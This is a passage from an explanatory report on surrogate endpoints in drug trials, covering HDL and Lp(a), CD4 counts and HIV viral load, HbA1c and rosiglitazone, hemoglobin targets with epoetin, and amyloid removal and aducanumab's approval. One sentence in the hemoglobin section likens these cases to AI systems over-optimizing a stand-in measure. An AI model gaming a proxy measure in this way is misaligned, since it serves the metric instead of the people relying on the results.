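The HDL results are individually imprecise, but none shows the protection that the population data predicted. LDL did even more harm than expected, perhaps because carriers have the higher level from birth. According to *HDL Is Not Dead Yet*, a variant of another gene, SCARB1, raises both HDL and the risk of heart disease. The paper also cites CETP variants that raise HDL and lower risk, but these variants also lower LDL, so the benefit may not come from HDL. Nurmohamed and colleagues describe an analysis in which the CETP variants' benefit per unit of LDL lowering matched that of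 variants in the genes that statins, ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors target.

If these results had existed in 2004, they would have been a good reason to doubt that torcetrapib would help. No one could have predicted from them that it would kill people, because a study of the CETP gene can't detect what the drug does elsewhere in the body.

Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, tried to fill that gap using blood samples from ILLUMINATE. Within three months, torcetrapib had changed the levels of 200 of the roughly 1,000 blood proteins measured. The researchers excluded those that cholesterol affects and ran genetic tests on 95 of the rest. Six appeared to influence blood pressure, four in the direction seen in the trial. Chance alone would put three in that direction on average, so the idea is promising but has little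 evidence behind it so far.

Genetic support doesn't guarantee that a drug will work either. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle similar to LDL, and genetic studies strongly suggest that high levels cause heart disease. In a trial of more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease, the drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by 78% but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events (American Heart Association, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*, 2026). Ray still thinks Lp(a) is a cause, and suggested in the interview with Campbell that lowering it might help only patients with higher levels, those whose other risks are uncontrolled, or those treated for longer. Any of these explanations could be right, but Ray offered them after the result was known. Genes affect Lp(a) from conception, while these patients started the drug when their arteries were already diseased.

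### CD4 counts and viral load in HIV

HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. Untreated patients with low CD4 counts fall ill and die sooner, so a drug that raised the count seemed likely to help. Zidovudine (AZT), the first HIV drug, had saved lives over a few months in patients with advanced disease. It also raised CD4 counts in people who still felt well. US guidelines set the threshold for starting treatment at 500 cells per microliter of blood, according to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*.

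Between 1988 and 1991, researchers in Britain, Ireland and France enrolled 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms in a randomized trial called Concorde. One group took zidovudine immediately, and the other took a placebo until they became ill or their CD4 counts stayed low. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts about 30 cells higher for three years, but by then 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died. Survival was 92% with immediate treatment and 94% with deferred treatment, a difference that could be due to chance.

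Nearly half of the deferred group in Concorde started zidovudine during the trial, often because their CD4 counts had dropped, which weakened the comparison. The 1993 paper *Surrogate endpoints* notes that trials with clinical endpoints become harder to interpret once doctors change treatment in response to a marker, and that CD4 measurements are very variable. But the two groups still took very different amounts of zidovudine, and the higher CD4 counts brought no detectable lasting benefit.

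ESPRIT, a trial published in 2009, tested interleukin-2, an immune signaling protein that makes CD4 cells multiply without reducing the virus. Researchers gave it to half of 4,111 patients on top of their usual HIV drugs. Those patients' CD4 counts averaged about 160 cells higher than the other group's, five times the difference in Concorde, but the treatment had no significant effect on serious HIV-related illness or death. The extra cells apparently did not protect patients the way cells spared from the virus do.

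*Viral load*, the amount of HIV in the blood, measures the cause of the disease. Zidovudine alone lowers it only partly and for a limited time, because HIV evolves resistance. Combinations of drugs can suppress the virus for years. In a 1997 US trial, ACTG 320, adding a protease inhibitor to two older drugs suppressed the virus in many more patients, and 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those taking only the two older drugs.

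Newer classes of HIV drugs block other viral enzymes or keep the virus out of cells. The FDA approved most of them based on viral load, without trials large enough to measure their effect on deaths, so there is less direct evidence that they save lives. But no class has been found that durably suppresses the virus while patients still develop AIDS at the old rate.

LDL and viral load are both on the causal path to disease, and several unrelated mechanisms can change them with similar results for patients. That is probably why they remained reliable surrogates through decades of designing drugs to target them.

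Concorde's result also made many doctors reluctant to treat HIV early, even after much better drugs arrived. US guidelines lowered the CD4 threshold for treatment to 350 in 2001 and 200 in 2003, later raised it, and dropped it altogether in 2013. The START trial tested early treatment with modern combinations in 4,685 people with counts above 500. *Effect of immediate initiation of antiretroviral therapy* reports that half started at once and half waited until their count fell to 350 or they developed AIDS or another reason for treatment. By 2015, immediate treatment had cut serious illness and death by more than half.

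## Blood sugar and hemoglobin: rosiglitazone and trials that pushed a marker further

Blood sugar can be too low and red blood cell counts can be too high, whereas a patient can't have too little HIV. The FDA accepts improvements in blood sugar and in hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, as evidence that a drug works. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar but caused heart failure and may have caused heart attacks. In other trials, doctors treated one group more intensively than another to bring blood sugar or hemoglobin closer to normal, and in several, the more intensively treated group had more deaths or strokes.

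### HbA1c and what it predicts

Sugar in the blood sticks to the hemoglobin in red cells, which live for about four months. The percentage of hemoglobin with sugar attached, called hemoglobin A1c or HbA1c, therefore reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Most healthy people are below 5.7%, and doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or higher.

High blood sugar slowly damages small blood vessels in the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Trials have shown that lowering HbA1c reduces this damage, so HbA1c is a good surrogate for it. But *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) points out that more than 65% of deaths in people with diabetes come from cardiovascular disease, and that lowering blood sugar has had unpredictable effects on heart attacks and strokes.

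### Rosiglitazone and the 2007 analysis

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, activates a receptor that switches dozens of genes on or off and makes the body more sensitive to insulin. The trials behind its 1999 approval measured blood sugar and HbA1c, and they were too small to show the drug's effects on the heart. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that European regulators first rejected the drug, then approved it in 2000, and that annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006.

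Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 randomized trials, in which 15,560 patients took rosiglitazone and 12,283 took a placebo or other diabetes drugs. Patients on rosiglitazone had 86 heart attacks and 39 cardiovascular deaths, compared with 72 heart attacks and 22 cardiovascular deaths in the comparison groups. The odds ratio was 1.43 for heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (0.98 to 2.74). Because heart attacks were rare in these trials, an odds ratio of 1.43 means the risk was about 43% higher.

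In these totals, the heart attack rate is slightly lower for rosiglitazone (86 of 15,560 patients) than for the comparison groups (72 of 12,283). Some trials were much longer than others, and ADOPT, a long trial with many heart attacks, assigned twice as many patients to comparison drugs as to rosiglitazone, which inflated the comparison total. Nissen and Wolski avoided this distortion by comparing the groups within each trial before combining the results. That was the right method, but there were only 158 heart attacks, and most of the trials had not been designed to count them.

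Other researchers soon showed how much the result depended on method. HealthDay reported that George Diamond and colleagues used alternative methods and got lower odds ratios that were no longer statistically significant. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, found that reasonable choices could shift the result in either direction. Nissen and Wolski had left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes, because an odds ratio can't be calculated from them. When Friedrich and colleagues included those trials by using differences in risk instead, the increase in heart attacks was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

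Some of the original trials compared rosiglitazone with another active drug. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference, the odds ratios rose and the excess of cardiovascular deaths became statistically significant. They estimated that in these comparisons the drug caused about one extra heart attack for every 476 patients, with a plausible range of one in 244 to one in 10,000.

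### RECORD and the second count

European regulators had asked for a long-term safety trial in 2000. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, ran the trial, called RECORD, with 4,447 patients already taking one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone and half added the other older drug. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that after 5.5 years, cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions were about equally common in the two groups (hazard ratio 0.99, 0.85 to 1.16).

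Doctors and patients in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, and FDA's advisers suspected from the low number of recorded events that investigators had missed some. FDA made GlaxoSmithKline commission a second count from Duke University's clinical research institute, which searched the original records for deaths, heart attacks and strokes and judged each one again. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports almost the same hazard ratios as before. This is reassuring about how the original investigators classified events, but a second count can't recover heart attacks that nobody recorded. The reviewers also thought they had enough information to classify only 45.5% of the deaths.

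Wallach and colleagues later obtained individual patient data from 33 trials. Earlier analyses had used the company's summaries for 29 of them, and in 26 of those 29 the patient data included additional heart attacks. The table compares the estimates, given as odds or hazard ratios.

| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) | not analyzed |
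| RECORD, first count | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 2.10 (1.35–3.27) |
| RECORD, second count | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) | not recounted |
| Wallach and colleagues, 33 trials | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 1.15 (0.55–2.41) | 1.54 (1.14–2.09) |

Rosiglitazone is known to raise the risk of heart failure because it makes the kidneys retain salt and water, and a weak heart can't pump the extra fluid. Researchers still dispute whether it also causes heart attacks. The RECORD trial didn't confirm the 43% increase in heart attacks, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include it.

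A smaller increase seems plausible, because rosiglitazone raised LDL cholesterol by 18.6% in the trials described on its label. Judging by the statin trials, such a rise from about 3 mmol/L would add about 15% to major coronary events over several years. This rough figure is close to the later estimates. Nissen and Wolski thought the harm in their data was too large and appeared too quickly for cholesterol alone to explain.

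Regulators responded differently to the same uncertainty. In July 2007 an FDA panel voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart trouble from poor blood supply, but 22 to 1 to keep it on sale. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010, while FDA kept it on sale but restricted it to special mail-order pharmacies. FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after the second count. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) reports FDA's statement that its "level of concern is considerably reduced". FDA ended the last special safety program in 2015 (FDA, 2015), when few US doctors still prescribed the drug.

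A closely related drug, pioglitazone, acts on the same receptor and lowers HbA1c about as much, but it may protect the heart. In a trial of 5,238 high-risk patients, heart attacks, strokes and deaths combined were 16% less common on pioglitazone than on placebo. That was a secondary result, and the broader primary outcome did not improve significantly. Pioglitazone also causes heart failure. If the two drugs do differ in their effect on heart attacks, the difference did not show up in HbA1c.

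### The 2008 requirement and the newer diabetes drugs

The rosiglitazone dispute led FDA to ask makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes for cardiovascular data. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) kept HbA1c as an acceptable main endpoint but required companies to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval, meaning that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If the data did not also rule out a 30% increase, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to do so. FDA asked companies to include older and sicker patients, because trials in healthier patients produce too few cardiovascular events.

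Companies ran these trials to show that their drugs were safe, but some of the drugs turned out to protect the heart. Each of the four trials below compared a drug with a placebo and allowed doctors to adjust patients' other diabetes drugs.

| Drug | HbA1c compared with placebo | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | Admission for heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin (2013) | 0.2–0.3 points lower | no difference | 27% more |
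| Sitagliptin (2015) | 0.3 points lower | no difference | no difference |
| Empagliflozin (2015) | 0.3–0.5 points lower | 14% less | 35% less |
| Liraglutide (2016) | 0.4 points lower | 13% less | no clear difference |

Judged by HbA1c, these drugs would have looked roughly equal. Empagliflozin also reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38% in about three years, while trials that used older drugs to lower HbA1c by nearly a full point did not clearly reduce them. Most of empagliflozin's benefit must therefore come from something other than lowering HbA1c. It is an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys excrete sugar and salt, and the loss of salt and water probably reduces strain on the heart.

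Researchers confirmed that blood sugar was not the main reason for the benefit by testing a related drug, dapagliflozin, in people with heart failure, more than half of whom did not have diabetes. Worsening heart failure and cardiovascular deaths fell by 26%, and patients without diabetes benefited as much as those with it. This new use for a diabetes drug grew out of a 2015 trial run to meet a safety requirement. Heart failure was only a secondary outcome in that trial, according to AJMC, a managed care journal.

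FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in 2020. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), explains that none of the required trials had found an increase in heart attacks or other events caused by poor blood supply. It proposes instead that companies collect at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug, including at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease. If 2% of patients a year had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, 4,000 patient-years would yield about 80 such events on the drug, too few to rule out a 30% increase or to detect a benefit like empagliflozin's. FDA had a reasonable case for dropping an expensive requirement after the trials found no excess of heart attacks, but a trial of this kind had exposed saxagliptin's heart failure risk.

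### Treating blood sugar harder

The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c further would be better for patients. It enrolled 10,251 North Americans with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Their average age was 62, and their HbA1c started slightly above 8%. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% in half of them, using as many drugs as needed, and for 7.0–7.9% in the rest.

The intensive group reached about 6.4% and the standard group about 7.5%. After about three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 1.01 to 1.46), or about one extra death for every 95 patients. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment early. Nonfatal heart attacks fell by 24%, so the intensive treatment did produce part of the benefit expected from lowering blood sugar.

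Other trials of intensive treatment did not find the same excess of deaths.

| Trial | Patients | HbA1c reached, intensive and standard | Deaths, intensive and standard | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% and 7.5% | 257 and 203 | 1.22 (1.01–1.46) |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.5% and 7.3% | 498 and 533 | 0.93 (0.83–1.06) |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% and 8.4% | 102 and 95 | 1.07 (0.81–1.42) |

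A British trial, UKPDS, enrolled people with newly diagnosed diabetes and reached an HbA1c of about 7.0% with intensive treatment and 7.9% without. Ten years after the trial ended, the patients assigned to intensive treatment with insulin or a sulfonylurea had 13% fewer deaths. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* describes a common explanation for the conflict: early treatment prevents damage, but the patients in the three later trials had been ill for years. That could explain why those trials showed less benefit than UKPDS, but it doesn't explain why ACCORD had excess deaths and ADVANCE didn't.

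ADVANCE brought HbA1c almost as low as ACCORD did, so the low level alone is unlikely to explain the extra deaths in ACCORD. ACCORD's doctors lowered it much faster and used more drugs. About 91% of the intensive group took rosiglitazone at some point, compared with 58% of the standard group, and more of the intensive group took insulin. About 10% of the intensive group needed medical help for dangerously low blood sugar, compared with 3.5% of the standard group. Many patients in the intensive group also gained a lot of weight.

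The investigators could not attribute the deaths to any of these plausible causes. A different trial analysis, reported in MDedge's *Data Add to Doubts About Tight Glucose Control*, found neither cardiovascular benefit nor harm from rosiglitazone. Low blood sugar didn't explain the excess deaths either, since patients who had a severe episode were no more likely to die in the intensive group than in the standard group.

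Chance may also have contributed, because the lower end of ACCORD's confidence interval is barely above 1. One re-analysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, reversed the result by adjusting for patients who switched treatment. That adjustment depends on assumptions about why they switched, so the original randomized comparison deserves more weight.

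### Raising hemoglobin to normal

Healthy kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys make too little, so patients become anemic. In 1989 FDA approved epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone, and it spared many dialysis patients from regular blood transfusions. Doctors used it to raise hemoglobin only part of the way to normal. Dialysis patients with higher hemoglobin lived longer, so many doctors expected that raising it fully to normal would save lives.

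Three large trials tested this. The first two used epoetin, and the third, TREAT, used darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative. The first trial measured hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, which is roughly three times the hemoglobin value in grams per deciliter (g/dL).

| Trial | Patients | Targets compared | Deaths, higher and lower | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
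| Normal Hematocrit (1998) | 1,233 on dialysis with heart disease | hematocrit of 42% or 30% | 183 and 150 | death or heart attack: risk ratio 1.3 (0.9–1.9) |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 with kidney disease, not on dialysis | hemoglobin of 13.5 or 11.3 g/dL | 52 and 36 | death, heart attack, stroke or admission for heart failure: hazard ratio 1.34 (1.03–1.74) |
| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 with diabetes and kidney disease | hemoglobin of 13 g/dL or placebo | 412 and 395 | stroke: hazard ratio 1.92 (1.38–2.68) |

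The investigators stopped the first two trials early. The Normal Hematocrit result was not statistically significant, but it made a benefit very unlikely. The clearest evidence of harm came from TREAT, in which 101 patients on darbepoetin had strokes, compared with 53 on placebo. Patients on placebo received darbepoetin only if their hemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. Darbepoetin didn't reduce deaths or cardiovascular events overall. It did reduce transfusions and slightly relieve fatigue, so some patients might reasonably accept the risk.

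In 2011 the FDA dropped its recommended hemoglobin range of 10–12 g/dL for these patients and instead told doctors to use the lowest dose that would avoid transfusions. Avoiding transfusions, unlike reaching a hemoglobin target, matters directly to patients.

### Whether the level or the treatment did the harm

In both groups of the Normal Hematocrit trial, patients who reached higher hematocrits died less often, but the group with the higher target had more deaths overall. Similarly, in ACCORD's intensive group, patients with the lowest HbA1c had the lowest death rate, and the excess deaths appeared only among those whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%.

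One interpretation is that the treatment caused the harm, rather than the level itself. When a patient's marker barely changes, a doctor with an ambitious target keeps raising the dose or adding drugs, so the patients who respond worst get the most treatment. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, the higher-target group received about three times as much epoetin as the other group. In TREAT, the quarter of patients whose hemoglobin rose least after the first two doses later received higher doses, and their death rate was 41% higher than that of the other patients on darbepoetin.

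But the patients who respond worst are also often the sickest, and they might have died sooner at any dose. Similarly, in CAST, people whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress were healthier to begin with. In the hemoglobin trials, investigators randomized patients to targets and adjusted doses to reach them, so the results show that aiming higher was harmful but can't separate the effect of the hemoglobin level from that of the drug.

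In the hemoglobin trials, the harm seems more likely to have come from the drug than from the higher hemoglobin level. Some dialysis patients keep a hemoglobin above 12 g/dL without any epoetin, and in observational data they don't die sooner than similar patients. Epoetin also raises blood pressure and makes clots more likely. The higher level may still have caused some of the harm, because thicker blood could contribute to strokes.

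In both cases, the marker kept improving after the treatment had stopped helping. Partly correcting anemia or high blood sugar prevents the worst effects, but further correction usually brings less benefit while the drugs' other effects continue to grow. AI systems show a similar pattern when developers optimize a stand-in measure too hard.

Pushing a marker further can also help patients. Besides the LDL trials, the best example is blood pressure. SPRINT compared systolic targets of below 120 and below 140 mm Hg in 9,361 people without diabetes. The lower target reduced major cardiovascular events by 25% and deaths by 27%, although it caused more fainting and sudden kidney problems. In people with diabetes, ACCORD compared the same two targets and found no significant difference in its main outcome, but BPROAD, a Chinese trial nearly three times as large as that comparison, later found 21%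 fewer major cardiovascular events with the lower target.

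## Amyloid plaque and the approval of aducanumab

In June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, for Alzheimer's disease because it removed deposits of a protein called amyloid from patients' brains. Flecainide and rosiglitazone came to market before any large trial had tested whether they helped patients, but aducanumab had already been through two such trials, and one had found no benefit. The FDA turned to amyloid removal as a surrogate endpoint only after its outside advisers had rejected the clinical evidence.

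### The amyloid hypothesis and the plaque scan

In Alzheimer's disease, plaques of amyloid beta, a protein fragment, collect between the brain's nerve cells, and tangles of another protein, tau, form inside them. According to the amyloid hypothesis, amyloid buildup starts the disease by triggering the tangles, and nerve cells then die.

The best evidence that amyloid causes Alzheimer's is genetic. Some families carry mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, or in genes for the enzyme that cuts it, and carriers accumulate amyloid and develop Alzheimer's unusually young. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026), led by staff of aducanumab's maker, Biogen, adds that plaque builds up for decades and then levels off years before patients lose their mental abilities. Amyloid could therefore cause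 the disease and still be a poor target once symptoms appear, because tau tangles may spread without it by then. Many older people also have plaque but no dementia.

Doctors measure plaque in living patients with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a radioactive tracer that sticks to plaque, and a scanner shows how much tracer collects in the brain. Researchers often report the result in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for people without amyloid buildup and 100 is the average for patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia. The tracers don't detect small, dissolved clumps of amyloid, which may do more damage than the plaques.

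Drugs that act on amyloid had a poor record before aducanumab. Semagacestat, verubecestat and lanabecestat blocked enzymes that produce it, and all failed in large trials. Patients on semagacestat declined faster than those on placebo. The antibodies bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab, which bind to amyloid, didn't slow the disease either. But none of these drugs removed much plaque, and some of the trials enrolled patients who turned out to have no amyloid buildup. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis could fairly say that nobody had yet tested plaque removal.

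### The EMERGE and ENGAGE trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to clumped amyloid, and it was the first drug to clear large amounts of plaque. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) describes Biogen's two trials of the drug, which had identical designs. EMERGE had 1,638 patients and ENGAGE had 1,647, all with early Alzheimer's and plaque on a scan. Patients in each trial received infusions every four weeks for a year and a half. A third received a high dose, a third a low dose and a third a placebo.

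The main endpoint was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them well, then rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The total runs from 0 to 18. The CDR-SB is a clinical endpoint, though it depends on judgment.

In March 2019, Biogen stopped both aducanumab trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, because an interim analysis had predicted that they would fail. The analysis assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials and pooled their results to predict the remaining data. But when the chances of success were calculated separately for each trial, the high dose had a 59% chance in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE, so by the trials' own rule they should have continued.

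Biogen then analyzed all the data collected before the announcement. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened by 1.35 points and those on placebo by 1.74, a 22% slower decline. The high dose also did better on three secondary scales. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2% faster than those on placebo. Yet the drug removed a great deal of plaque in both trials. After 78 weeks, 48% of scanned high-dose patients in EMERGE and 31% in ENGAGE had amyloid levels below a proposed cutoff for amyloid buildup.

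Biogen attributed the difference between the trials mainly to dose. Partway through, it had raised the high dose for carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's and of brain swelling on these drugs. EMERGE had enrolled more slowly, so the change applied to more of its patients. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE reached full dosing. ENGAGE's high-dose group also happened to include a few more patients whose disease progressed very fast.

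The FDA's statisticians were not convinced by the dose explanation, according to internal minutes in *Aduhelm Investigation* (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022). Among EMERGE patients enrolled after the change, the low dose did better than the high dose. Patients without APOE4 generally received more of the drug throughout but benefited less than carriers. Both facts count against the dose explanation, although subgroup comparisons are noisy and could mislead in either direction.

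It is simpler to average the trials, since their designs were the same. On average, patients declined about 0.18 points more slowly on the high dose than on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 points slower to 0.03 points faster. Aducanumab may well slow decline, but probably by less than it appeared to in EMERGE.

### The switch to accelerated approval

In November 2020, FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain. The committee did not discuss accelerated approval. Billy Dunn, the head of FDA's neuroscience office, told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

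FDA's reviewers disagreed about whether to approve aducanumab. In the agency's summary review, Dunn (2021) reports that the clinical and pharmacology reviewers favored regular approval, while the statistical reviewer opposed any approval because one trial's positive result conflicted with another's negative result. On April 7, 2021, a council of senior officials responded unfavorably to the case for regular approval. Three weeks later, FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead, which it granted on June 7.

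Officials told Pink Sheet that accelerated approval "fit like a glove" (*Aduhelm's 'Complex' Circumstances Drove Extensive In-House Advice Process Before Accelerated Approval*). Lon Schneider, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Southern California, called the decision "face-saving" in an interview with Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research. According to Advisory Board (2021), one internal objection was that accelerated approval normally goes to drugs that haven't yet been through large trials. The council replied that the law allows it for any drug that affects a surrogate reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The council is probably right about the law, but it didn't answer the scientific objection. Three members of the advisory committee resigned within days of the approval.

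Staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce investigated the approval for 18 months. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), lists at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between FDA and Biogen in one year, many without proper records. FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for FDA's advisers, which FDA's internal review later judged inappropriate because its offices disagreed so much about the drug. Regulators have good reasons to help a company interpret a confusing trial, but the officials who had spent a year doing so with Biogen were then among those judging the result.

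The FDA initially approved aducanumab for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only in people in the early stages of the disease. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and projected peak sales of $18 billion a year. The company calculated that the drug could cost Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, $12 billion in a single year.

Those sales never came. The FDA narrowed the label to early disease within weeks of approval, and Biogen halved the price at the end of 2021. In April 2022, Medicare decided to cover amyloid antibodies that had accelerated approval only for patients in randomized trials, which eliminated most of the market for aducanumab. Congress tightened the rules on confirmatory trials later that year.

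The conflicting results on whether aducanumab helps patients came before its approval, and no later trial has settled the question. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial before there was a result. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) incorrectly states that later results showed the drug had no effect on patients.

### FDA's argument for plaque

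Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) set out the agency's reasoning in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*. They agreed with the advisers that the trials did not convincingly show a clinical benefit. But the law requires only that a surrogate be reasonably likely to predict benefit, and they thought plaque met that standard. Their main reasons were that greater plaque removal generally went with slower decline across aducanumab's trials, and that FDA's pharmacologists had found a similar pattern in published results for other antibodies. They did not count the earlier failures against plaque, because those drugs had removed little or none of it. Patients had also told the agency that they would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier treatment, since nobody can restore the brain function lost while waiting.

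One objection is that the argument is partly circular. As BioCentury pointed out, FDA found Biogen's clinical data too weak to show that the drug worked, then used the same data to argue that plaque removal predicts benefit. Data from other drugs supported the argument better because they were independent of EMERGE. In March 2021, Eli Lilly published a trial of its antibody donanemab in 257 patients. The drug cleared plaque and slowed decline on a combined scale of thinking and daily function. Alzforum published a suggestion that this result changed FDA's mind. It may have helped, but senior officials told the congressional investigators that the switch came only after the unfavorable meeting in April.

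### Lecanemab, donanemab and gantenerumab

Results from large trials of three more plaque-clearing antibodies have come out since then, and they provide a much better test than the FDA had in 2021. In the table, a negative CDR-SB difference means slower decline than on placebo. The results are at 18 months, except for gantenerumab, which are at 27 months, and the aducanumab rows show the high dose.

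| Drug and trial | Plaque removed, compared with placebo (centiloids) | CDR-SB difference (95% confidence interval) | Brain swelling, drug and placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 64 | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) | 35% and 2% |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 53 | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) | 36% and 3% |
| Lecanemab, CLARITY AD | 59 | −0.45 (−0.67 to −0.23) | 13% and 2% |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 86 | −0.70 (−0.95 to −0.45) | 24% and 2% |
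| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 66 | −0.31 (−0.66 to 0.05) | 25% and 3% (both trials) |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 57 | −0.19 (−0.55 to 0.17) | |

Lecanemab and donanemab slowed decline by 27% and 29%. Neither gantenerumab trial succeeded on its own, but Chen and colleagues note that the two combined showed a statistically significant benefit. This suggests that gantenerumab, which cleared plaque, also had a clinical effect, but one too small for either trial to detect alone.

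The swelling usually causes no symptoms and resolves, but it can lead to seizures and occasionally death. The drugs also cause small bleeds in the brain. Scans showed bleeding in 17% of patients on lecanemab, compared with 9% on placebo, and in 31% on donanemab, compared with 14% on placebo. Three patients in the donanemab trial died after serious swelling or bleeding. In 2025, FDA approved a slower increase in donanemab's starting doses. In a later trial, 14% of patients on the slower schedule had swelling within six months, compared with 24% on the original schedule.

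FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because it removed plaque, and regular approval that July because of the CLARITY AD results. Donanemab received regular approval in July 2024. European regulators refused both drugs because of their side effects and limited benefit, but reversed both decisions after re-examination. Both drugs reached the European market in 2025. The European approvals exclude patients with two copies of APOE4, who have the highest risk of brain swelling.

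In Pink Sheet's *Relitigating Aduhelm*, Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of FDA's drug center, defended the aducanumab decision by citing lecanemab's approval. Lecanemab's success makes plaque a more credible surrogate, but it can't show that aducanumab works. FDA has remained cautious in its updated draft guidance on Alzheimer's drugs, under which whether any surrogate is acceptable depends on the details of each program, according to Pink Sheet's *As Aducanumab's US FDA Review Progressed, Support Grew For Accelerated Approval*.

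### Does removing plaque predict slower decline?

Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025) conducted the most thorough test across trials in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*. They analyzed 23 randomized trials of seven antibodies and found a strong trial-level association between a drug's effect on plaque and its effect on CDR-SB. This association predicts that a drug that removed no plaque would have almost no effect on decline, and that one that removed as much as aducanumab did in EMERGE would reduce decline by about 0.4 points.

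The same line predicts a slowing of more than 0.3 points for the high-dose group in ENGAGE, but that group showed none. Chance could explain most of that gap. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between plaque removal and slower decline across treatment groups, which rises to 0.84 without ENGAGE's high-dose group. Biogen's earlier analysis of aducanumab alone also left that group out. Leaving out the result that contradicts a surrogate is a bad way to test the surrogate, but here the correlation is high with or without that result.

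However, Ren and colleagues found the relationship very uncertain within any single drug, partly because each drug had few trials. The link was weak on another scale of thinking and memory, and they found no clear link on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short memory test that often misses small changes. All seven drugs were antibodies against amyloid, and nobody has yet cleared plaque by an unrelated method and then measured decline. The evidence for plaque is therefore less varied than the evidence for blood pressure and LDL cholesterol.

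Brain swelling could also produce a false association between plaque removal and clinical benefit. Drugs that clear more plaque tend to cause more swelling, and a patient who has extra scans or misses doses because of it may guess that they are on the real drug. If that belief affects the CDR-SB interview, the drugs that remove the most plaque will seem to work best. But the clinicians who rated patients in EMERGE didn't know about the swelling, and patients without swelling benefited about as much as those with it. Gantenerumab also caused a lot of swelling but had little benefit. Unblinding therefore probably explains at most part of the effect.

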